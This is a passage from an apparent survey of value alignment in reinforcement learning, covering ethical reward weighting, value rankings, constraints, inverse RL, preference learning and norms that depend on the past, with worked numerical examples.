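The result was no surprise. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had written of the same run that "it could not be otherwise", since tabular Q-learning finds the best policy if it trains for long enough and they had chosen the weight to make the ethical policy the best. The run checks the calculation but doesn't test agents that learn less perfectly, and for those the smallest weight is risky. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy is worth only about 0.012 more than the norm-abiding one, on a total of 2.29. A neural network that estimated these values with an error of 1% could easily rank the wrong one higher.

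Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to change the agent's original environment as little as possible. A designer less sure of the model would want some margin above that minimum. If the bin were one step further away, the agent would have to give up 20 to earn −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1, so the weight would need to be at least 11.9. An agent trained with a weight of 7.1 in that world would not use the bin every time.

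### What the theorems prove

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if an ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises the ethical reward alone is ethical. This is because no policy can score above 0 on violations or above the maximum on good deeds. If one policy reaches both limits, any policy with an equally high sum must reach both too.

The second theorem is that, for any finite MDP in which an ethical policy exists, the method gives the ethical reward enough weight that every policy with the highest combined reward is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can. An unethical policy may do better on the task, but it always earns less ethical reward than an ethical policy, so a large enough weight makes the loss exceed the gain. A finite MDP has a finite number of policies that involve no random choices, so the designer can find the weight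 needed to rule out each unethical policy and choose a weight large enough to rule out all of them.

These results are sound, but they assume that somebody has already chosen the value and written down its norms and scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that they address the technical half of Gabriel's problem and leave the choice of values to others. If the norms leave out something important, the agent can still cause harm even though the proof holds.

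The agent must also find the best policy, and the guarantee does not cover any norms it breaks while it is learning.

The strongest assumption is that the designer knows the model, including the probability of every outcome, because the hull cannot be calculated without it. The calculation that finds the right weight also finds the ethical policy, so in the civility game the researchers could have copied this policy straight into the agent and skipped the training. The method makes more sense when one organisation controls the environment and other people supply the agents that learn in it, but the agents' owners would then have to accept the organisation's reward. It could also make sense if a designer worked out the weight in a simplified model and used it to train an agent in a richer one, although the theorems would no longer apply.

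### Several agents at once

The civility game began in 2020 as a problem with several learning agents. The 2021 and 2022 versions simplify it by giving the second agent a fixed routine. When both agents learn, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, and a weight that is large enough in one setup may be too small in the other.

Suppose two delivery robots each find litter on the way to a single charging point. A robot that stops to bin it loses 7 points if the other robot also stops, and 12 if the other hurries ahead and takes the charger. If the designer rewards binning with 8 points, each robot does best by copying the other. They may both learn to bin the litter or both learn to hurry, and in either case neither can improve its score by changing alone. With a reward of 13 points, binning is best whatever the other robot does.

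In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar extended ethical embedding to groups of agents that learn together. They tested it on a version of the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. The agents learned to make up for inequalities between them, in line with the value of beneficence.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose using multi-objective RL to design protocols that fit an organisation's values and to train its members to respect them. They consider this especially difficult when the values conflict.

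### Ranking several values

A household robot needs other values besides civility. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single value with a value system, a list of values in order of priority. The agent's task becomes one of these values, called achievement, and the designer may not rank it first.

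They compare policies lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The policy with the best score on the first value wins, whatever its other scores. The second value matters only if policies tie on the first, and so on. The following table lists the four actions in their small example from best to worst.

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Total with weights 4, 3 and 1 |
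|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 33 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

A and B tie on the first value, and A scores higher on the second. The last column shows that a weighted sum can give the same result. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite model, some set of positive weights makes the agent choose a policy that the strict ordering would have chosen. They find the weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum subject to a list of inequalities. Each inequality requires the ethical policy to score higher than one of the other policies on the hull.

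They tried this on a simulated car in a small grid of streets, with safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement third. The car can move up to two squares at a time. Two pedestrians walk around the streets and choose crossings at random. The car earns 14 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It also loses 10 on safety for running into a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area.

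The hull contained 14 policies. A car that maximized only achievement scored 10 on it, with penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy scored 6 on achievement and had no penalties. A Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy when the weights were 1 on achievement, 0.75 on comfort and 0.55 on safety.

The designer ranked the task last, but both ethical weights are smaller than the weight on the task. The weights alone therefore give the wrong order of priorities. The ethical weights can be this small because a penalty of 10 is already large compared with the few points the car gains by taking risks.

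The calculation becomes slow as the number of values grows. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this in a grid world called WalkRoom, which has one dimension for each value. The table shows the average time taken to compute the hull when each dimension is seven squares long.

| Values | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
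| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

The number of states grows along with the number of values here, so not all of the delay comes from the values themselves. Across the sizes they tried, 13 of the 64 configurations took more than ten hours. Real roads have far more states than any of these grids.

The remaining steps, choosing the ethical policy and finding its weights, took about a hundredth of a second even with seven values. The hull already contains a best policy for every possible ranking, so if people reorder the values, the designer only has to repeat these steps. This helps when people disagree, because they can see what each ranking would lead to before they settle on one.

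Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published a longer paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, again with a car and the values of safety, comfort and achievement. They report that the ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. They also measured how the computation needed to find that behaviour grows with the number of values.

### When a strict ranking goes too far

In the car experiment, the agent could reach its destination without hitting anybody or driving over a bump. If every route had a bump, a car that ranked comfort strictly above achievement would never set off. It would also lose an hour to avoid one small bump. Weights that match the ranking exactly would produce the same behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise fixed rankings of values.

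Putting safety first leads to a similar problem, because almost every movement carries some risk. Let *s* be a car's speed, between 0 and 1. Suppose its progress is worth *s* and the danger it creates is s². A strict ranking with safety first chooses a speed of 0, because any movement creates some danger. A weighted sum gives

total = s − w × s²

which is highest at s = 1/(2w) for weights of at least 0.5. With a weight of 10 the car drives at 0.05, and with a weight of 1,000 it drives at 0.0005. No weight makes it stop completely. The theorem about rankings does not apply, because the car can choose from infinitely many speeds, and there is always a slower one that is only slightly safer.

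In this case the weighted sum is arguably better, since people do accept small risks to get somewhere. But someone then has to justify the specific weight, not just make it large enough, because it determines how fast the car drives past a school.

### Ethics as a limit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein objected to putting ethics into the objective at all in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). They argued that small changes to an objective can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, and that a single objective mixes the task with the ethics, which means converting between things that may have no common measure.

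The civility game partly supports the first objection. As the weight rises from 5.1 to 5.3, the agent goes from hitting people half the time to never hitting anyone. But a designer who has computed the hull knows exactly where this change happens. The objection is much stronger when the problem is too large to compute the hull and the designer has to guess the weight.

The second objection applies less to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, because they do not claim that binning the garbage is worth exactly 7.1 points. Any weight above 7 gives the same policy, so the number only has to be large enough to put ethics first. But if the agent faces a situation outside the model, like the bin one step further away, the number determines how much other reward the agent will give up to act ethically.

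Svegliato and colleagues keep the two apart. Their system looks for the policy that does best at the task among those that satisfy a moral principle. The principle gives a yes or no answer for each policy, and the designer can choose between three kinds:

- The policy must never enter a forbidden state. They base this on divine command theory, which says that an act is wrong if God forbids it.
- The expected total of penalties for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance. They base this on Ross's prima facie duties.
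- The policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state. They base this on virtue ethics.

They describe these as simplified versions of the theories. The second only partly avoids the problem of common measure, because the designer still has to give each neglected duty a penalty and add the penalties up.

They tested the system on a simulated car crossing a city with heavy pedestrian traffic 20% of the time. They measured the "price of morality", which is the value the car loses on its task by following the principle. Here it mostly reflects travel time. On three trips, the price was 15% to 20% for a car that could never exceed the speed limit. When they also forbade driving at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic, it rose to between 21% and 28%. For a car that copied a cautious driver who also avoided highways and places crowded with students, it was between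 30% and 94%. Raising the tolerance for neglected duties from 3 to 9 lowered the price from 16–24% to 7–19%. A designer can more easily show these percentages than a weight of 7.1 to the people the car will affect.

### Experts try both methods

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the same car in two ways. The car was allowed to drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It was never allowed to drive fast in heavy traffic. In one task the experts had to implement these rules by changing the reward function, and in the other by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance.

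With the second method, every expert produced a car that met the requirements and made the best use of the allowance. Most did not when they used the first method, changing the reward. Some of those cars were faster but broke the rules too often, and others were slower than they needed to be. The first method also took longer, at 45 minutes on average compared with 24 for the second.

Seven people is a small sample, and the requirement suited the researchers' method because "at most once on average" is already a limit. A limit of this kind can be impossible to express as a weight. Suppose a careful trip takes 30 minutes with no violations, and a hurried one takes 20 minutes with two. The best way to average one violation is to choose between the trips by coin toss, which takes 25 minutes on average. If the designer adds a penalty of *w* minutes for each violation, the careful trip counts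 as 30 minutes and the hurried one as 20 + 2*w*. The car then always hurries if *w* is below 5 and never hurries if it is above 5. At exactly 5 the trips tie, and the car has no reason to choose each of them half the time. In the simulations, one car with a tolerance did choose its speed on the first road partly at random.

It is odd to decide how to treat pedestrians by coin toss, and many people would prefer a rule that applied on every trip. The experts could have used a large penalty for such a rule. They also had to choose their rewards by hand. With Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, they could have computed a sufficient weight for any norm the car was able to obey completely, so the study is better evidence against guessing weights than against using them.

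Li and Okhrin's driving agents were also safer with a limit on risk than with a penalty for it, but a larger penalty might have made them just as safe.

### What a limit leaves out

A limit gives the agent no reason to do better than the minimum. In the civility game, a rule against hitting the other agent leads to the norm-abiding policy, which scores 1.43 on the task and uses the bin only when it has to. Strictly ranking ethics first leads to the ethical policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues raise this objection to constrained MDPs, the standard model for RL with limits, which they say cannot express an ordering of objectives like theirs.

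A designer can get around this by first finding the highest ethical score that any policy can reach, which is 0.24 in the game, and then finding the policy that does best at the task among those with an ethical score of at least 0.24. This gives the ethical policy, but the designer has to solve the problem twice, and a minimum set slightly too high would rule out every policy.

The methods also differ when the agent cannot obey every norm. Suppose a care robot must never enter a bedroom without permission and must always help a person who has fallen. A resident falls in her bedroom and is unconscious, so she cannot give permission. If both norms are strict limits, no policy is acceptable. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and say the developer should reconsider the system's moral requirements. If the model includes this emergency, the developer discovers the conflict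 before the robot enters the care home.

With a strict ranking, the robot keeps whichever norm protects the higher value, whereas with a weighted sum it breaks whichever norm carries the smaller penalty. If the designer has followed the 2022 method and given every violation a penalty of 1, the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for entering the bedroom and at least 1 for staying outside. If the resident is beyond help after one time step, the two penalties are equal, and whether the robot goes in depends on its ordinary task.

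## Learning the reward from people

The care robot has no clear reason to enter the bedroom, because its designer gave every violation the same penalty. A good human carer would go straight in. If the robot could learn from carers like this, nobody would have to work out how much worse it is to leave a resident on the floor than to enter a resident's room without permission.

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also worry that designers cannot list every ethical question in advance, and they add that a reward suited to one situation may not suit another. For example, the designer of a supermarket robot would like to concentrate on finding items and paying for them, but the robot may also come across a lost child or a wet floor. Wu and Lin would rather have agents learn ethical behaviour from people.

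### Watching someone do the task

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the RL problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward. It starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty they identify is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

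Suppose the household robot watches its owner carry the box around the vase. The robot assumes that she earns 10 for delivering the box and loses an unknown amount *w* if the vase breaks. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight is worth 10 − *w* to her and going around is worth 9, so the robot can infer from her choice only that *w* is more than 1, which allows both 2 and 2,000. In another room, the detour takes five steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. A robot that estimated *w* as 2 would break the vase there, because going straight would be worth 8, while a robot that estimated it as 2,000 would take the detour.

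The owner may not care about the vase at all. Perhaps the floor beside it was wet. Even a reward of 0 for everything fits what the robot saw, because every route would then be equally good.

More examples of the same trip would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about someone's best behaviour does not identify the reward. But they show that watching the same person in sufficiently different environments helps, under certain assumptions about how people choose. If the owner also takes the five-step detour, *w* must be more than 3.44. If she would rather break the vase than take a ten-step detour, which is worth 3.87, *w* must be less than 6.13.

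Designers usually narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken and the number of vases broken. The algorithm tries a set of weights, works out the best policy for them, compares how often each feature occurs under that policy with how often it occurs in the demonstrations, and then adjusts the weights. A well-known version by Abbeel and Ng produces several possible sets of weights. The designer then chooses between them by looking at the behaviour each one leads to (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, 2018). This choice is still an ethical judgment, though recognising good behaviour may be easier than writing a reward for it. The designer also has to choose the features. If broken vases are not among them, the robot cannot learn that breaking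 them is bad, however many demonstrations it sees.

### A person who teaches and a robot that is unsure

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two further problems with using IRL for value alignment. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own.

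The other problem is that standard IRL assumes people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for teaching. Someone who just makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot less than she could by explaining the steps, showing it where she keeps the spare coffee, and letting it try for itself, even if the first few cups were bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe alignment as a two-player game they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both players receive the person's reward, so both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns.

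In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot does not know θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it considered all values of θ equally likely at the start, its best estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

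Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects them. In their simulated navigation task, an expert went directly to the place with the highest reward, and the robot learned where that was but little else. The robot learned a more accurate reward from a demonstration designed to teach, which also showed it a second rewarding place.

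Finding the best pair of policies for the two players can be reduced to solving a single POMDP, the kind of problem that Abel and colleagues used for "Cake or Death". This is much easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with different information, but it can still be very hard. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that people could also find optimal teaching harder than giving ordinary demonstrations, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as how to do the task.

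A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, which a robot with a fixed reward lacks. But this is a different uncertainty from that of Abel and colleagues' agent, which is unsure what is ethical. If the owner does not care about her flatmate's vase, a robot that learns her reward perfectly will not value it either.

### Stories

People have already written down a great deal about how to behave, much of it in stories. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, proposed turning such stories into rewards. According to Georgia Tech's description of the system, an earlier program, Scheherazade, collects stories about an everyday activity from people on the internet and combines them into a plot graph of the events that normally happen and their order. A second program, Quixote, turns the graph into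 a reward signal. An RL agent then earns reward for acting like the protagonist of the stories and loses it for acting randomly or like the antagonist.

The test case was a trip to the pharmacy. A robot rewarded only for fetching a prescription quickly might rob the pharmacy. According to Discover, Riedl collected stories about such trips, and the system derived from them a sequence of steps that included standing in line and handing over the prescription. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports that in at least one scenario the robot learned to take the time to go to the bank for money.

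Stories can cover situations that would be dangerous or expensive to demonstrate. They also often explain why people do things, although a plot graph keeps mainly the order of events. Wu and Lin object that stories may not be detailed enough for skills such as driving. A novel might mention that somebody drove carefully past a school without giving the speed.

Storytellers also leave out what they expect everyone to know. For example, few people who describe a trip to the pharmacy mention that they did not push anyone over. Protagonists sometimes behave badly, so someone has to choose the stories. Riedl and Harrison's method best suits routine errands, where most storytellers agree on what a decent person does.

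### What most people do

Demonstrations of a particular task can be hard to collect, but records of people walking, shopping and driving for their own reasons are plentiful. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do. Their method, ethics shaping, gives an agent its ordinary task reward, plus a penalty or bonus when the agent departs from what people usually do.

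The method first estimates how likely people are to take each action in a given state. It then compares these probabilities with the agent's own:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it, the agent receives a penalty.
- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent receives a bonus for taking it.
- In all other cases, the reward stays the same.

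The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all actions, of the agent's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the human one.

Suppose a car can drive over an injured cat or steer around it, and people drive over it 5% of the time. If the agent does so 90% of the time, the divergence is

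0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38

The designer multiplies this divergence by a chosen number to get the penalty. If the agent learns to hit the cat only 10% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.02, so the agent can keep hitting a few cats with almost no penalty. The penalty measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, which may be quite different from how much harm it does.

Wu and Lin tested the method in two driving simulations. The car lost 20 for a collision with another car and gained 0.5 for driving straight in both. In the first, injured cats lay in some of the lanes, and hitting them did not affect the ordinary reward. With ethics shaping, the car hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in its ordinary reward or its number of collisions. In the second, elderly people with dementia were trapped in the traffic, and the car could rescue them by driving to where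 they were. It rescued many more with ethics shaping. Its ordinary reward was slightly lower because it had to change lanes more often, but it had about as many collisions as it did without ethics shaping.

In a third test, a robot crossed a room to fetch milk and could comfort crying babies on the way. It comforted more babies than the simulated people it had learned from, because they helped only babies next to them, whereas the robot learned to plan a route past several. This is an advantage of combining human data with RL instead of just copying people.

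However, Wu and Lin generated all the human data with rules they had written themselves, rather than collecting it from real people. In the driving test with cats, the simulated drivers avoided the cats first and other cars second, which would be a bad rule on a real road. The experiments show that an agent can learn an ethical rule from examples of people who follow it while doing something else, but they do not test whether people's ordinary behaviour follows the right rules.

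That assumption is plausible for running people over but weaker for speeding, which many drivers do. The method could also discourage unusually good behaviour. If almost nobody stops to help a stranded motorist, a car that does may receive a penalty. Robots can also safely do some things that people sensibly avoid, such as reaching into a fire.

### Learning not to eat ghosts

In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), Noothigattu and colleagues tried to have an agent learn a constraint separately from its task. They used Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special dot, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The researchers defined eating ghosts as wrong, and the agent had to learn this rule from 100 demonstrations.

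They described each move by four features and used IRL to find a weight for each. As a check, they first ran the method on games played by an agent that ate ghosts freely. The table compares the points in the game with the learned weights, which are multiplied by 1,000.

| Event | Points in the game | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from play that avoids ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
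| Winning | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The large negative weight in the last column shows that the method found the constraint. But the weights from ordinary play make eating a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, while in the game it is worth less than half as much. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the learned weights and the game's own rewards are almost equivalent in terms of the best policy. Again, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The learned weights are good enough to reproduce the play, but a designer should not read them as a measure of how much each event matters.

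An agent trained on the weights in the last column ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370. Another agent, trained on the ordinary points, scored 1,676.

The researchers then trained a third component, the orchestrator, to choose which of these two policies to follow at each step. A designer sets how much the constraint matters with a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ was at most 0.215, Pac-Man ate many ghosts, and when it was above 0.22, he ate almost none. At moderate values above 0.22, the orchestrator learned to follow the cautious policy whenever a ghost was edible and the greedy policy the rest of the time. An observer can see which policy the orchestrator is following at any moment, which would help in investigating an accident.

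Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward mixes points for playing well with penalties for doing wrong, so it provides no separate standard for judging whether the agent behaves morally. The last column of the table supports their objection, since it still includes rewards for eating dots and winning. A designer could try to separate the points from the penalties by comparing demonstrations with and without the constraint, but the uncertainty in the weights would make this difficult.

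The researchers also specified more by hand than the phrase "learning from examples" suggests. The number of ghosts eaten was one of the four features, so the agent only had to learn whether eating them was good or bad. The demonstrations came from another agent, which the researchers had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then made that agent move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They note that in a real application the demonstrations would have to come from people.

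### Asking people to judge

People can often say which of two actions is better even if they could not perform either. Comparisons also provide information that demonstrations leave out. If someone always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, watching them will never reveal whether *b* is better than *c*, which an agent needs to know when *a* is not available.

To learn a reward from comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is

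P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two options. If they are equal, the probability is one half. As A's reward rises above B's, the probability approaches 1.

With the patient who refuses her tablet, the care robot could ask her why (option A) or crush the tablet into her yoghurt (option B). If the current reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 that people will prefer A. If 90 out of 100 people actually prefer A, training widens the gap between the rewards until the predicted probability is 0.9, which happens when the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Only the gap affects the prediction, so rewards of 12.2 and 10 would fit just as well as 2.2 and 0.

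A large gap means that people reliably choose A over B, but B may be only slightly worse. If 90 out of 100 people would rather have their tea in a cup than in a glass, the gap is also 2.2, and the robot will treat serving tea in a glass as no better than deceiving a patient. Researchers can correct this if they think to ask people to compare these two actions directly.

The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train RL agents from people's comparisons. Engineers later applied the same idea to language models. People compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training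 the language model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Knoks and Slavkovik complain that researchers who let people train or correct an agent often do not ask whether the process is appropriate or whether the people's answers are suitable. They add that such an agent may not behave as well in a new environment, and that it cannot justify a decision except by saying that it maximised its reward. There is good reason to take the first complaint seriously, since Mbrice and colleagues' car learned from two raters and then hit more pedestrians than it had to. The formula treats every answer as evidence about the reward, even if the person was tired and guessed.

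### Learning from thieves

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, question the assumption that a robot can learn ethics by watching people. They imagine a shop that sells a trinket. It costs 30 dollars but is worth 60 to the customer, who can buy it or walk out without paying. A thief who gets caught receives a penalty of 100. If *p* is the chance of being caught, and we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, the two options are worth

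buying: 60 − 30 = 30

stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing yields more reward than not stealing whenever *p* is less than 0.3. At 0.1, for example, stealing is worth 50. An ordinary RL agent will learn to steal, and so will a robot that infers its reward from watching such agents.

Watching customers pay may not solve the problem. If the chance of being caught is 0.5, stealing is worth only 10, so even a customer with no objection to theft would buy the trinket. A robot that saw only this shop could conclude that people care only about money and punishment. It would then steal in a shop where the chance of being caught was 0.05, because stealing there would be worth 55. To learn honesty, it would have to see people pay when they could easily get away with theft. A customer who paid in the second shop would show that she had some other reason not to steal, worth at least 25 to her.

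Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the danger of bad examples affects every method that learns morality by observation, not only IRL. But they think IRL makes the problem harder to correct, because the robot has no explicit rule against theft that someone could discuss with it or change. A learner also cannot control which situations it sees, and even if it always saw the right behaviour, it would not know the reason for it. One carer may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding the patient's hand. Both are following the same norm, but a robot that only watches them may treat their behaviour as contradictory. Arnold and colleagues also prove that a reward function cannot capture some norms about the order of events unless the state records enough of the past.

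Wu and Lin reply that their method does not depend on a few expert demonstrators. If 5% of shoppers steal, the agent can recognise theft as something people rarely do and receive a penalty for it. This works well when few people steal, but it fails if bad behaviour is common.

In cooperative IRL, a person who knows that the robot is learning can deliberately set a good example, such as by paying in a shop with no cameras. Asking people to compare behaviours goes further, because people can condemn what they themselves do. A shoplifter may say that buying is better than stealing, and someone who speeds past a school may not want a driverless car to copy him. But people can also approve of bad things, so asking them only reduces the problem.

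Arnold and colleagues recommend combining RL with explicit norms. The agent first finds the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible, then chooses the ones that maximise its reward. In their example, a robot on a grid can reach either of two goals, and a norm forbids the nearer one. The robot goes to the other, even if the forbidden goal has a higher reward. People could teach the robot new norms in ordinary language. It could also infer norms from behaviour and store them as logical rules that people can inspect.

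Explicit norms are clearly the best answer for theft, because nearly everyone accepts the rule and it is easy to state. The robot would still need to recognise an act as theft, which is simple in the trinket shop but harder when a customer picks up a free sample. Explicit norms help less with the supermarket robot that meets a lost child, because nobody had written a rule for that case. A designer could reasonably use them for serious and well-understood wrongs and have the robot learn the rest from people.

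### Whose values

So far, the robot has learned from people as if they all agreed. Suppose that six of the ten residents of a care home want the robot to wait outside their bedrooms at night, and four want it to come in and check on them. If a designer pools their answers, the comparison formula gives waiting outside a slightly higher reward than coming in, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A robot that maximises this reward will wait outside all ten rooms. The formula treats the four residents' answers as occasional mistakes by a single person who prefers the robot to wait outside.

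Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn a separate reward for each person. The robot first learns what each value means in a particular setting, a meaning they assume everyone agrees on. It then learns how much weight each person gives to each value. They call these weights the person's value system.

For example, a driver can take a short route through a city centre or a longer one on a highway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, because congestion wastes fuel. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability has these totals:

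city: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

She takes the highway, even though she values efficiency more and the city route is more efficient. Someone who ranked the values strictly, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' agents do, would take the city route.

To learn what the values mean, the researchers used comparisons that stated how much better one option was than the other. They then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer from each agent's behaviour how much weight it gave each value. They tested this on simulated firefighters, who had to balance professionalism against saving as many people as possible. The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly and predicted over 99% of their preferences between pairs of action sequences.

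A second test used 714 segments of Shanghai's road network and simulated drivers that assigned weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table shows four of the drivers, with their weights in that order.

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
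| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

The second driver did not care about sustainability, but the method assigned sustainability a weight of almost 0.15. The learned policy still matched the driver's choice of routes. In this network, faster routes usually use less fuel too, so a driver who wants only to arrive quickly can look like one who also cares about sustainability. The error would matter if the learned weights were used on roads where faster routes used more fuel, or if a city counted its drivers' weights as votes for sustainability.

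These simulated agents always act on their values, and the researchers gave the method the agents' complete policies instead of a limited number of observed trips. Real people get tired, follow habits and have needs that compete with their values. The firefighter test also used 10,000 comparisons for each value, far more than most people would be willing to make.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that the assumption that people share the same meanings of values may fail in a multicultural society. Fairness, for instance, can mean giving as much as you receive or dividing work equally. Two people who both give fairness a high weight could want opposite things, and a method that learned a single meaning would misrepresent at least one of them.

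If the robot can learn each resident's wishes, it can enter four bedrooms and wait outside six. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) suggests another way to accommodate differences, which is to adjust an agent's behaviour after training. Its method controls separate ethical attributes without retraining, which can be slow and expensive, so a designer could in principle choose different settings for different users.

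Separate rewards are less useful when one action affects several people. The residents also share a corridor, and the robot cannot both leave the light on for those who fear falling and turn it off for those who cannot sleep. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have studied how to combine people's value systems for single decisions, but have not yet tested this for sequences of actions. A driverless car could learn from its passengers how much they value speed and comfort. How it drives also affects the cyclists it overtakes, but it may never have had a chance to learn what they want.

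## What a reward function can and cannot express

Learning a reward from people can work only if some reward function expresses what they want. Arnold and colleagues show that there may be no such function, even for two simple norms about the order of events.

### Norms that depend on the past

Their example uses abstract symbols, but we can set it in a care home. A robot moves between a kitchen, a corridor and a resident's bedroom, and the corridor is the only way from one room to the other. The robot has to follow two norms:

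- After the kitchen, go into the corridor and then into the bedroom, to deliver a meal.
- After the bedroom, go into the corridor and then not back into the bedroom, so that the resident can eat in peace.

The correct route is kitchen, corridor, bedroom, corridor, kitchen, and so on. In the corridor, the robot should turn towards the bedroom if it came from the kitchen, and towards the kitchen if it came from the bedroom. But if the state records only where the robot is now, the two situations look identical, and a policy has to treat them the same way.

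Arnold and colleagues write that any such policy breaks the norms half the time. This would be right if the robot always arrived equally often from each room, but its own choices determine where it arrives from. A robot that always turns towards the bedroom makes one correct delivery and then disturbs the resident on every later trip. A robot that always turns towards the kitchen never delivers a meal. If the robot turns towards the bedroom at random with probability *x*, the share of its turns that are correct in the long run is

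(1 − x) × x + x × (1 − x) = 2x(1 − x)

which is at most one half, when *x* is 0.5. Half is therefore the best the robot can do, and it has to toss a coin to achieve it.

Every finite MDP has a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state, so no reward for moving between these three places can make alternating better than every such policy.

Adding the missing history to the state solves the problem. If the designer splits the corridor into "corridor, from the kitchen" and "corridor, from the bedroom", a penalty of 1 for each wrong turn is enough to teach the robot both norms. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting".

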